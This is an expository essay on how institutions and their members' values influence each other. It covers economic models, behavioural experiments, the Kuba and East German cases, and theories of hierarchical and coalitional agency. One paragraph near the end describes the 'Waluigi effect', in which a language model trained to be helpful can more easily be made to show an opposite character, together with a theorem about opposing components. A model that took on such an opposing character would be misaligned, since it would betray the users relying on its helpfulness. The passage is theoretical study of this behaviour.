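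Acemoglu and Robinson explain such changes by distinguishing the ideas available in a culture from the way people connect them. The available ideas and their possible connections form a *culture set*, which changes slowly. A particular pattern of connections is a *cultural configuration*, which can change quickly. For example, if people connect the ideas of hierarchy, obedience and virtue, then obeying those in power is virtuous in itself. If they drop the connection between hierarchy and virtue, they may conclude that only virtuous rulers deserve obedience, and the same three ideas can then justify removing a king. In seventeenth-century England, both sides drew on the Bible and ancient custom, one to defend the divine right of kings and the other to argue that rulers answer to the people. Similarly, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people have used Confucian ideas to justify autocracy in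 mainland China and democracy in Taiwan.

Four ideas have six possible connections, which gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but a culture may allow far fewer. Some ideas are *entangled*, so people cannot connect one of them to something new without connecting the others too. The Indian caste system, for example, tied occupation to religious duty, purity and rank. In colonial census data published by E. A. H. Blunt in 1931, about 75 per cent of the members of sweeper and goldsmith castes still did their caste's traditional work. Acemoglu and Robinson expect cultures with entangled ideas to adapt less easily, although such cultures may coordinate people better while circumstances stay the same.

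Reformers may therefore not have to wait for a new generation to establish a new institution if they can justify it with ideas that people already hold. But opponents can use the same ideas, so much depends on who wins the argument. Acemoglu and Robinson leave a formal account of how people win such arguments to later research.

### Habits that carry over

People also belong to several institutions at once, so an engineer who learns to keep quiet at work may keep quiet at a residents' meeting too. In *Bootstrapping Sustainability Norms in Cultural–Institutional Coevolutionary Systems*, Bednar and Page (2026) call this a *behavioural spillover* and distinguish it from a *domain externality*, in which behaviour in one area of life changes what people gain from their actions in another. In their example, residents of a city on a river get more out of paying for parks if they have also cooperated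 to clean the water and the air.

In one model, pairs of people play the same game in three domains, two environmental and one social. Each person gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. A person who behaves the same way in all three domains receives a bonus α, which represents spillover between domains. Cooperating in the social domain earns a person an extra β for each environmental domain in which everyone cooperates.

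Suppose everyone helps to clean the river and the air but nobody pays for parks. Someone who starts paying alone gives up 2 and gains 2β + α, where β is the externality and α is the spillover, so paying becomes worthwhile once 2β + α is greater than 2. A strong enough externality can make it worthwhile without any spillover. Now suppose people cooperate only on parks. Someone who stops paying gets 3 + α instead of 4, so a spillover greater than 1 ends cooperation on parks too. Pressure to be consistent can therefore spread bad behaviour as well as good.

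Neither mechanism helps if nobody cooperates in any domain. There is then no environmental cooperation to make parks more valuable, and the bonus for consistency goes to people who never cooperate. Bednar and Page show that no combination of α and β can remove this outcome. Direct rewards could, but they have to be larger because of the spillover. With these payoffs and an α of 1, a reward for cooperating in a single domain has to exceed 3 to persuade the first person, compared with 2 without the spillover.

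### Could history contradict these models?

The main objection to this family of models is that they can fit almost any history. An institution that lasts can be called self-reinforcing, and one that collapses can be called self-undermining. A reform that takes hold can be explained by values and institutions amplifying each other, and one that fades by their dampening each other or by the country starting on the wrong side of a boundary. The models also allow change to be either gradual or sudden. The same approach has been stretched to cover very different cases. *Culture, Institutions & the Long Divergence* (Bisin, Rubin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why some states became theocratic and others secular.

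Greif and Laitin partly concede the point when they write that the line between a fixed condition and a quasi-parameter "is not rigid" and depends on observation. A historian who already knows what happened in Genoa can choose quasi-parameters that make the outcome look inevitable. *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* makes a related criticism, that Greif's framework captures the interaction of rules, organisations and beliefs but loses some empirical clarity. Evidence is also scarce. Coleman complained in 1986, in a passage quoted in Shugyokai's *An inclination to combinatorics* (2023), that at the level of whole societies "there is ordinarily too little variation" to test such relations.

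Greif has argued elsewhere that the approach yields refutable predictions about which institutions can prevail in a given situation. It can do so if researchers make their predictions before they know the outcome, as Greif and Laitin did in 2004. They predicted that politics in Nigeria would remain divided along tribal lines, because the federal system rewarded groups that claimed to be distinct. In Estonia they expected the division between Estonians and Russian-speakers to fade as Russian-speakers learned Estonian and assimilated. These forecasts have the merit that they could turn out wrong, but they give no date by which the Estonian division should have faded, so a defender could always say that the change needs more time.

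A more rigorous test would fix the measurements and the boundary in advance. In the toy model, an institution of quality 0.7 should last if more than about 47 per cent of people have the trait and decay otherwise. With real estimates instead of invented ones, a researcher could sort towns or firms by their starting points, watch what the same reform does in each, and reject the model if success did not depend on which side of the boundary they started. Using towns or firms also eases Coleman's problem, because there are many more of them than states.

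Some of the theories also rule out particular patterns. In Bisin and Verdier's model, if values and institutions reinforce each other near a stable resting point, a society can't swing back and forth as it settles there. Evidence of both reinforcement and such swings would count against the model. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is harder to refute because a researcher can decide after a sudden change that the ideas involved must have been flexible. Acemoglu and Robinson propose using software to measure how closely ideas are tied together in historical texts. Researchers could take that measurement from texts written before a political crisis, predict which cultures would adapt quickly, and check whether they did.

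## What do experiments and history show about that influence?

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to states, so they assign them to different rules in an hour-long game. They pay volunteers real money, vary whether the rules make cooperation worthwhile, and then see how the same people behave when those rules no longer apply. Historical comparisons, such as between people on either side of a river where a kingdom ended, are less controlled but cover generations.

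### Habits learned in a game

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In one environment, each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. Cheating a cooperative partner gained 1 unit immediately but put 3 units at risk in each later round, of which there were seven on average. In the other environment, the chance was 1/8, and cheating gained 2 units against an expected loss of less than half a unit. People mostly learned to cooperate in the first environment and to cheat in the second.

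Everyone then played several one-off games with anonymous partners. In the *dictator game*, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. People from the cooperative environment gave 22.7 per cent, and people from the other gave 9.5 per cent. Expectations about the stranger's behaviour can't explain the difference, since the stranger makes no choices. Wealth can't explain it either, because Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting sums so that people from the cooperative environment did not end the first stage richer.

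However, Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to an environment, and with only six sessions, one unusual session could have affected the result considerably. They got a similar result online with 237 Americans, who gave 27.4 per cent after the cooperative environment and 16.5 per cent after the other, although the recipients had taken no part in the first stage. Comparing the two environments also cannot show whether the cooperative one made people more generous or the other made them less so.

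Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, put 516 people into groups of three. In each of ten rounds, members chose how much of 140 points to put into a common project that benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. In some groups, a central authority, similar to a tax office, inspected each member with a probability of between 5 and 20 per cent and fined them 1.5 points for every point they had kept. Members contributed about 46 per cent of their points without inspections and 83 per cent with them. A 5 per cent chance of inspection raised contributions about as much as a 20 per cent chance, though even 20 per cent was too low to make full contribution the most profitable choice.

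In a later dictator game with a stranger, people who had experienced inspections gave 32.4 per cent, and the others gave 25.3 per cent. The effect was clear when the dictator game came straight after the group project (36.8 against 25.2 per cent). When people played another game in between, the gap shrank to 28.1 against 25.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. The effect did not differ significantly between the two orders, so this is only a hint that the habit fades or is easily disturbed.

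In samples of 707 and 1,705 Americans, Stagnaro and colleagues also found that people with more confidence in the police and courts gave more in the dictator game. But confidence explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in giving, and the link may exist because generous people think better of institutions.

These experiments measure what people do after leaving an institution, but people more often live under several sets of rules at once, the situation Bednar and Page modelled. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) had groups play two identical games in which members contributed to a common good, and enforced cooperation in only one of them. Cooperation generally rose in the other game too, by up to 30 to 40 per cent as much as in the game with enforcement.

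The type of incentive may affect how long the change lasts. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, cites two meta-analyses in which both punishments and rewards increased cooperation. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, withdrew such incentives partway through an experiment. Contributions did not immediately fall to the level of groups that had never had incentives, and they held up much better after rewards than after sanctions. However, "long-term" in a laboratory means later in the same experiment. People who move from long repeated games to very short ones start out fairly cooperative but quickly learn to cheat.

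The reason habits carry over is less clear. Peysakhovich and Rand think that people turn whatever usually works for them into a rule of thumb, then apply it without thinking in unfamiliar situations. In their experiment, the environment had much less effect on people who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers. This explanation draws on a wider theory that intuition favours cooperation, and the evidence for that theory is mixed. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a well-known 2012 experiment on intuitive cooperation, all of which failed. But Stagnaro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies that supports the theory. The failed replications weaken the explanation more than the finding that habits carry over, because people could carry habits from one game to another for some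 other reason.

### Dishonest bankers

Real institutions may also teach people to behave badly. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, knowing which results could earn them money. Half had first answered questions about their jobs, and half about everyday life. Honest reports would average 50 per cent winning tosses. The everyday-life group reported 51.6 per cent, and the job group reported 58.2 per cent. Employees in other industries did not become less honest when reminded of their work, so Cohn and colleagues blamed the culture of banking.

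Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the task with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a healthy culture may be more willing to let researchers in, which would bias any replication towards finding no effect. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the original bank, and a theory that counts only the banks where the effect appears would be impossible to refute. The studies show at most that some banks have a culture that encourages dishonesty, not that banking in general makes people dishonest.

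The two experiments also didn't test whether a bank changes its staff. Reminding people of their job can bring out a norm they associate with it, but doesn't show where they learned that norm. The bank may have taught it to them or hired people who already accepted it.

### The Kuba Kingdom

In the 1620s an outsider named Shyaam united a group of villages and chieftaincies in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He founded the Kuba Kingdom, which had taxes, a police force, trial by jury and several levels of appeal court. The kingdom expanded until it reached large rivers. The Lele lived across one of these rivers. They had migrated to the region with the central Kuba peoples and shared their origin myth, but never had a centralised state.

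In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) used this history to study whether living under a strong state makes people's descendants more inclined to follow rules. They tested 499 people, including 80 Kuba, in the city of Kananga, outside the old kingdom. Testing people who now live in the same city makes it more likely that any difference comes from their values rather than their surroundings.

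Each participant sat alone in a tent with 30 banknotes, worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, they decided silently which colour stood for themselves and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. After the roll, they put one note in the envelope of whoever's colour came up. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but an honest group would give away about half the money, and participants gave away a third on average.

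Out of 3,000 francs, the Kuba gave away about 112 fewer than the others, a gap of just under 4 percentage points. Among the 105 participants who were either central Kuba or Lele, the gap was about 165 francs after adjusting for age, sex and survey year. In a separate game that let people pocket some of the money, 10 per cent of the Kuba stole, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others. These percentages amount to about 8 and 16 people, so the theft result alone would be weak evidence, but it is consistent with the result with the die.

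Lowes and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents care how their children behave and teaching them to dislike cheating takes effort. If courts and police will stop the children from cheating anyway, parents have less reason to make that effort. The survey evidence fits this. Kuba parents placed less importance than other parents on teaching obedience and rule-following, but did not differ significantly on unrelated qualities such as imagination. Bisin and Verdier's model allows for this kind of dampening.

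The result seems to contradict the laboratory studies, in which good rules made people behave better afterwards, but both could be right because they concern different processes. The laboratory studies followed the same people for about an hour, which is long enough for habits to form but too short to capture any effect on how people raise their children. They also measured generosity, whereas the Kuba study measured obedience to rules that nobody enforced. Stagnaro and colleagues mention an Israeli daycare centre where more parents came late after it began fining them for late pickups. An institution can therefore weaken people's own motives even in the short run, perhaps when it turns an obligation into something they can pay for.

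### Germany after reunification

Germany's division allows a similar comparison on a larger scale. East Germans lived under a communist government for four decades, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived longer under communism. The data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care. Depending on the group, East Germans in 1997 were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that the state should provide it.

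The gap narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close in one to two generations, but it has proved more persistent. By 2017 it was between 4 and 12 points smaller than in 1997, but most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, not from people changing their minds. At that pace, the difference over support for the sick would last about another century. Some of the gap has also passed to people who never lived under communism. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to favour state support for families and, less certainly, for the old. Being born in the East made no clear difference after accounting for parents, which suggests that these views spread more through families than through neighbourhoods.

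The comparison cannot show which part of life in East Germany was responsible. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination, such as teaching the virtues of communism in schools. But people may also have got used to relying on the state, and the two explanations have different implications for a democracy with a generous welfare system and no indoctrination. The survey first asked the question seven years after reunification, by which time many East Germans had lived through privatisation and unemployment. Accounting for regional unemployment reduces the estimated gap but does not remove it. The regions also differed before the division, and many people left the East before 1961. The larger gap among older people is evidence that time under communism mattered, but older workers may also have found the transition harder.

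The Kuba study has the same limitation. Lowes and colleagues studied one state, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of its courts, police, taxes and other institutions. They found no evidence that present income, colonial investment or attitudes to the former president Mobutu explained their result. But the 80 Kuba participants share a single history. Interviewing more of them would measure the difference more precisely, but it would not show whether the difference was caused by the courts or by something else that affected only one side of the river in the past four centuries. To find out, researchers would need to compare many kingdoms that differed in one institution at a time.

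### People who choose their own rules

Members can change an institution by leaving it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people, in groups of 12, choose between two institutions in each of 30 rounds. In both, members received 20 tokens and could contribute to a common project. The researchers multiplied each institution's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In an institution with 12 members, a contributor got back only about 0.13 tokens for each token contributed. In one institution, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish others, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

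By the last round, 93 per cent of people had chosen the institution with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the institution without sanctions. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The table gives the results for the final round.

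| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions | Average earnings with sanctions | Average earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 92.9% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 81.3% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88.2% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 63.9% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 91.7% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 91.7% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83.3% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 96.5% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

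Before collecting data, Lo Iacono and colleagues set three criteria for a successful replication, based on people's choices, contributions and profits. Five laboratories met all three. The difference in profits was not significant in Warsaw or Oxford, and too few people in Oxford chose sanctions. No other experiment in this section has nearly as strong a replication record.

However, the experiment made it unusually easy to choose well. After every round, participants saw what people in each institution had contributed and earned, and they could switch freely. Citizens rarely see their own country compared with another in this way, and an engineer who dislikes a firm's promotion rules may have to quit to escape them. The researchers also wrote both sets of rules, so the experiment shows how people choose between institutions but not how they invent or reform them.

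Letting people choose a rule may also change how well it works. This is hard to measure, because people who vote for a rule against cheating may be more cooperative anyway. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had participants play a prisoner's dilemma and then vote on whether to introduce fines for cheating. A computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or ignore it and impose its own decision. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fines, but differed in whether the vote had counted. The fines increased cooperation more when the group had chosen them. If firms work similarly, a quality bonus that engineers had voted for would work better than an identical one imposed by their managers.

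It is less certain that the benefit of voting extends beyond the rule itself. In the experiment by Engl and colleagues, the spillover to the unregulated game grew over time if the group had voted for its institution but not if the researchers had imposed it. Additional treatments indicated that this difference was mainly due to how the institution changed over time, not to members having chosen it.

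### Which influence has better evidence?

The influence of institutions on their members is better established. Several randomized experiments have found it, and the German and Kuba studies suggest that it can last for generations. Its direction is much harder to predict, since the Kuba study found that a strong state made people less inclined to follow rules.

There is good evidence that people move to institutions that serve them better, but this doesn't show that people's *values* change institutions. The best historical evidence for that is indirect. Lowes and colleagues found a larger Kuba effect when they compared only the central Kuba and the Lele, whose ancestors had a common culture before the kingdom existed. They take this as a sign that, in the wider region, peoples who already valued rules were more likely to build strong states, which would partly hide the state's negative effect.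 The idea is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to support it, and could easily differ by chance. With the same adjustments, the effect was a reduction of 88 francs in the full sample (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 170) and 165 francs among the central Kuba and Lele (about 26 to 304).

An experiment could test the whole loop by putting people through Peysakhovich and Rand's two environments and then letting them choose between institutions with and without sanctions. Their second experiment, with 122 people, provides some evidence about one step. Those from the cooperative environment were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards others. Sanctions by fellow members work only if enough people will pay for them, so good rules might produce the people who sustain them. However, Stagnaro and colleagues found no direct effect of central inspections on willingness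 to punish, so inspections may make people more generous without making them more willing to punish others themselves.

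## Is there a general theory of how a collective agent relates to its members?

Researchers have studied how firms shape their staff, how boards combine votes and how states affect their citizens' values, but they use a different model for each. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague wants one theory for all these cases. Jan Kulveit, who founded the group, compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists knew a lot about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for them.

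The group uses "horizontal" for relations between agents at the same level, such as two firms or two states. It wants a "vertical game theory" for the relation between a collective agent and its members. Kulveit calls the subject *hierarchical agency*. The term covers any arrangement in which it is useful to treat the systems at two or more levels as agents.

### What the theory would have to do

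Kulveit sets three requirements:

1. The theory uses the same kind of object at every level. If employees are agents, the firm must be an agent too, so that it can in turn be a member of something larger.
2. It is expressive enough for real situations, such as conflicts between levels or a firm whose beliefs differ from its employees' beliefs.
3. Its objects represent intentions, including what an agent wants from the levels above and below it.

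The third requirement excludes some promising mathematics. *Cartesian frames*, devised by Scott Garrabrant, flexibly divide the world into an agent and its environment. But the objects in them have no goals, so the frames cannot express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

Cults and families that work well are good tests of a general theory. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Kulveit describes a cult as a collective that gains agency at its members' expense, so that they come to resemble robots carrying out the group's strategy. Theories based on preferences have trouble explaining what is wrong with this, because converted members want what the cult wants and approve of it when asked. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes people more able to pursue their own aims.

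The other phenomenon is conflict between a team and its firm, which can compete for the loyalty of someone who belongs to both. For example, the washing-machine firm's design department may want an engineer to defend the department's budget, while the firm wants the same engineer to admit that the budget is too large.

### Economics and social choice

A commenter on the group's announcement replied that organisational economics already contains much game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. Its main tool is the principal–agent model. Suppose an engineer would need to be paid at least €200 to make careful testing worth the effort, and careful testing raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 70 per cent. The firm can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Careful testing makes the engineer 20 percentage points more likely to receive the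 bonus, so the bonus must be at least €1,000 for the expected gain to reach €200.

If the firm can get the engineer to care about a successful launch as much as about an extra €400, a bonus of €600 is enough, which saves the firm €280 per launch on average (70 per cent of €400). A profit-maximising firm would therefore pay up to €280 per launch to make the engineer this loyal. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton have modelled firms that invest in their workers' loyalty. Other economists have studied agents who serve two principals at once, and their work covers much of the conflict between the department and the firm.

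So economics can already express more of what Kulveit wants than the group's announcement suggests. However, these models usually take the firm as a given decision-maker with a goal such as profit. They describe how the firm deals with the engineer but not how engineers, managers and owners together make up the firm. In Kulveit's terms, this is a horizontal game between unequal players. Kulveit stresses that a higher level does not mean more power. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is made up of its members but is much weaker than they are.

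Social choice theory starts from the members and derives the collective's choice. Kulveit objects that it describes only the members' influence on the collective, not the collective's influence on them, and that its result is typically a different kind of object from the members, such as a contract. The second objection is too sweeping, because Harsanyi's theorem turns the members' utility functions into a utility function for the group. The first is more serious, because social choice theory takes the members' preferences as fixed and so cannot represent a cult changing them. If we apply the theory after the cult has changed its members' preferences, the cult appears to serve them very well.

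Markets allow influence in both directions, since traders determine prices and prices affect what traders do. Kulveit thinks this makes markets a good topic to study, but finds them too limited because traders interact only by buying and selling. If they can also make private deals, the outcome changes. Members who are bad at calculating may also lose all their influence.

### Active inference

Kulveit is most hopeful about mathematics related to *active inference*, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. On a related view, called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and mainly passes on the errors in its predictions. An older view held that the brain builds up a picture of the world from raw sensory data.

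In active inference, an agent can remove a prediction error in two ways. Someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea, and finds that they are not, can revise the prediction or pick up the cup. The theory describes both as reducing *free energy*, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise of an observation. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person's model assigned to the observation.

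The theory assumes that some predictions are fixed, because otherwise such an agent might seem to want nothing except predictable surroundings. For example, when our body temperature drops, we cannot adjust our prediction to match, so we have to warm up. We then learn other predictions that serve this one, such as that we will be wearing a jacket when it is 10 degrees outside, and these learned predictions work like goals.

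We can therefore write a goal as a set of probabilities and treat the logarithm of each probability as a utility. Suppose someone's fixed prediction is a 0.9 chance of being warm and a 0.1 chance of being cold. The utilities are ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.1 = −2.30. If taking a jacket gives a 95 per cent chance of being warm, its expected utility is −0.22. If leaving it at home gives a 20 per cent chance, the expected utility is −1.86, so the person takes the jacket. (This leaves out the value the theory gives to gathering information.)

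The theory appeals to Kulveit because it expresses everything as roughly the same kind of object, a belief, and lets predictions pass up and down between levels. For example, a firm could have a fixed prediction that its employees are loyal, and act on them until they became loyal.

*As One and Many* (preprint 2024, published in *Entropy* in 2025) studies how this works for groups. According to its abstract, active inference agents can form a larger agent with its own model of the world if they maintain a *Markov blanket* around the group. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside, so that anyone who knows their state learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. For a firm, the blanket might consist of orders, deliveries, payments and messages.

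Applying this to real groups raises several problems. Jelle Bruineberg and other philosophers have objected that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that finding one does not establish a real boundary between an agent and the world. Even a crowd could have a Markov blanket, if the people at its edge screen those in the middle from the traffic. Many real collectives also lack a clean blanket, because their members are influenced by other groups they belong to. An engineer, for example, brings the influence of a family and perhaps a union to work.

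It is also unclear what in a firm corresponds to an animal's body temperature. Evolution fixed the temperature that animals predict, but a board can revise almost any of a firm's targets. If sales are below forecast, we can use the theory to predict whether the firm will improve its machines or lower the forecast only if we already know which of its predictions are fixed.

Another objection, from Richard Ngo, is that active inference agents can compete with one another, but the parts within each agent only cooperate. He argues that the theory therefore treats one level differently from the rest and does not explain how departments can mislead each other. Kulveit acknowledges that the mathematics is unfinished, comparing it to quantum physics in the 1920s, and is unsure whether trying to explain all living things with it is too ambitious.

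### Multilevel selection

*Multilevel selection*, a theory from evolutionary biology, applies in the same form to cells, organisms and groups. It describes what happens when a trait puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group but gives the group an advantage over other groups.

Suppose there are two groups of ten individuals, one with 8 cooperators and the other with 2. A non-cooperator's fitness, its average number of offspring, is 1 + 3p, where p is the share of cooperators in its group. A cooperator's fitness is 0.5 lower. Offspring inherit their parent's behaviour and stay in its group.

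| | Cooperators' fitness | Others' fitness | Cooperators in next generation | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2.9 | 3.4 | 23.2 of 30 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Second group | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 of 15 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Both groups | – | – | 25.4 of 45 | 0.50 → 0.56 |

Cooperators become rarer in each group but more common overall, because the group with more of them grows twice as fast. An equation by George Price divides the overall change into two parts. Here, the difference in growth between the groups adds 0.100 to the cooperators' share, and competition within the groups subtracts 0.036, for a net gain of 0.064.

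The advantage is temporary if the groups never mix. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 0.65 in the third generation and then falls towards zero, because their share keeps shrinking within both groups. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps creating groups with different shares of cooperators, as when groups regularly break up and cooperators find one another again.

The same reasoning applies to habits that people copy. Engineers who hide faults may be promoted and imitated within their firm while the firm loses business to more honest competitors. Multilevel selection therefore meets Kulveit's first requirement and describes some conflicts between levels. Cancer is an extreme case, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body.

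But the theory does not represent intentions, since a group can grow faster than another without intending to. It describes a firm that deliberately makes its employees loyal in the same way as a firm whose disloyal employees happened to leave.

A related theory suggests why obedient members might be bad for a collective. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) models systems as stacks of layers and proves that the higher layers can adapt well only if the lower layers are adaptable enough. Bennett illustrates this with the military practice of mission command, in which units closest to the situation may depart from detailed orders to serve the commander's aim. If the theorem carries over to cults, a cult that leaves its members unable to think for themselves will be worse at coping with change. But Bennett offers the human examples as illustrations,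 not evidence, and the theorem covers only the ability to adapt, not goals.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo's proposal, *coalitional agency*, is that agents consist of members that both compete and cooperate, and that these members consist of smaller members. An early sketch, *Coalitional agency*, gives the United States as an example, since it began as a coalition of states and has since balanced their rights against the benefits of central power. The sketch treats even a single agent's goals as members that look after their own interests. These goals bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the whole set of goals more systematic.

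It is unclear what would make such members keep their bargains, because an agent may later find that keeping a promise its earlier, less informed self made is strongly against its interests. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises gives its future selves a reason to break the promises it makes now.

Ngo's later version concentrates on how members would organise themselves. They cannot foresee every decision they will face, so they bargain over a procedure instead of over outcomes. They would want it to be *incentive-compatible*, which means that each member does best by following it honestly. Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of the job:

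- **Markets for beliefs.** Suppose a contract pays €1 if the firm's new model sells well, and its price is 40 cents. A department that thinks the chance is 60 per cent expects to gain 20 cents by buying one, and its purchases push the price up. Members who bet on claims they don't believe can expect to lose money.
- **Auctions for actions.** A complex plan works only if someone coordinates all of it, so members bid for the right to carry out their plan and collect the reward. A department that expects its plan to earn €100,000 has no reason to bid €120,000.
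- **Votes for values.** No later event will reveal which values were correct, so there is nothing to bet on. Ngo favours random ballots, which choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Random ballots encourage compromise. Suppose two equally large factions each value their favourite design at 10, their rival's at 0 and a compromise at 7. If both vote for their favourites, each gets 5 on average, so both do better by agreeing to vote for the compromise. But a faction may start from an extreme position to win more concessions.

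Drawing one ballot at random was also the rule under which Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries could not be modelled as agents. Ngo's proposal may avoid this problem because it compares each plan with the whole distribution of votes rather than a single ballot.

Ngo's central hypothesis is that expected-utility maximisers who bargained ideally over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. We could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the results of the vote its goals. Nobody has proved this, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative. One commenter argued that members would want an arrangement with no alternative that is better for everyone, and that this leads back to a single agent maximising expected utility. This is another form of the dispute about Alice, Bob and the cake, which depends on how far the members can trust one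 another.

Large organisations also have a practical reason to be wary of letting every member weigh in on every decision. Doing so could make their parts less separate, which the economist Robin Hanson has described as a cause of decay. Ngo suggests giving members distinct responsibilities, or reorganising them from time to time, although members may not trust a reorganisation from above.

Coalitional agency would meet Kulveit's first requirement, because any member can itself be a coalition. Whether it meets the third depends on the unproved hypothesis. So far, coalitional agency also explains little about how a coalition might deliberately change its members, as a cult does.

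### Agents pooled from other agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves some results about a simpler kind of composite agent. As in active inference, each agent is a set of probabilities for different outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. An agent left alone brings about outcomes with those probabilities.

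There are two common ways to combine such agents. A *linear pool* averages their probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies them:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z,

where the weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and converting the result back into probabilities. It also gives every member a veto, since an outcome to which one member gives a probability of zero gets zero in the pool.

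A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that all members can gain only if the pool is logarithmic and there are at least three possible outcomes. The table applies a construction from their proof to two departments with equal weights. Both mainly want the firm's standard model, but each also has its own favourite project.

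| | Design | Purchasing | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Design's project | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Purchasing's project | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Each department's expected utility | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.204 | −0.561 |

Both departments gain from the logarithmic pool because it concentrates on what they agree about, and lose from the linear pool because it often results in a project that one of them strongly dislikes.

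With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool's probabilities always lie between those of its members. If one department gives launching a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.8, a pool with equal weights gives it about 0.71. The first department gains because its preferred outcome, launching, has become more likely, but the second loses. If they prefer different outcomes, both lose. Even with three outcomes, some sets of agents have no weights that would benefit them all.

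These gains depend heavily on the assumption that a department on its own chooses at random, according to its probabilities. The design department's utility for the standard model is ln 0.899 = −0.106, so it could do better alone than in the pool by choosing that model every time. The theorem therefore does not show that agents who maximise their utility would want to merge.

In this framework, replacing a member with a set of smaller agents whose pooled probabilities match the member's leaves the whole unchanged. But a member can gain from the pool while one of its own parts loses. For example, a firm might benefit from joining an industry association that harms one of the firm's departments.

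Another theorem concerns the "Waluigi effect" in language models, in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite character. Lee and colleagues show that if a helpful component gains enough weight while the model's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, either opposing components must gain weight or other helpful ones must lose it. Similarly, a firm that gives its quality team more influence but keeps its policy nearly the same must strengthen the team's opponents or weaken its allies. The paper does not claim that such components correspond to identifiable parts of a real model.

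Pooled agents meet Kulveit's first requirement and, in a simple way, the third. They are much less expressive than he wants, because members can't bargain, lie or change one another. The framework also fails the cult test. If every member has come to have the same probabilities as the group, each member's gain from belonging is exactly zero, and the framework doesn't measure what members lost as their probabilities changed.

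### Is a single theory the right aim?

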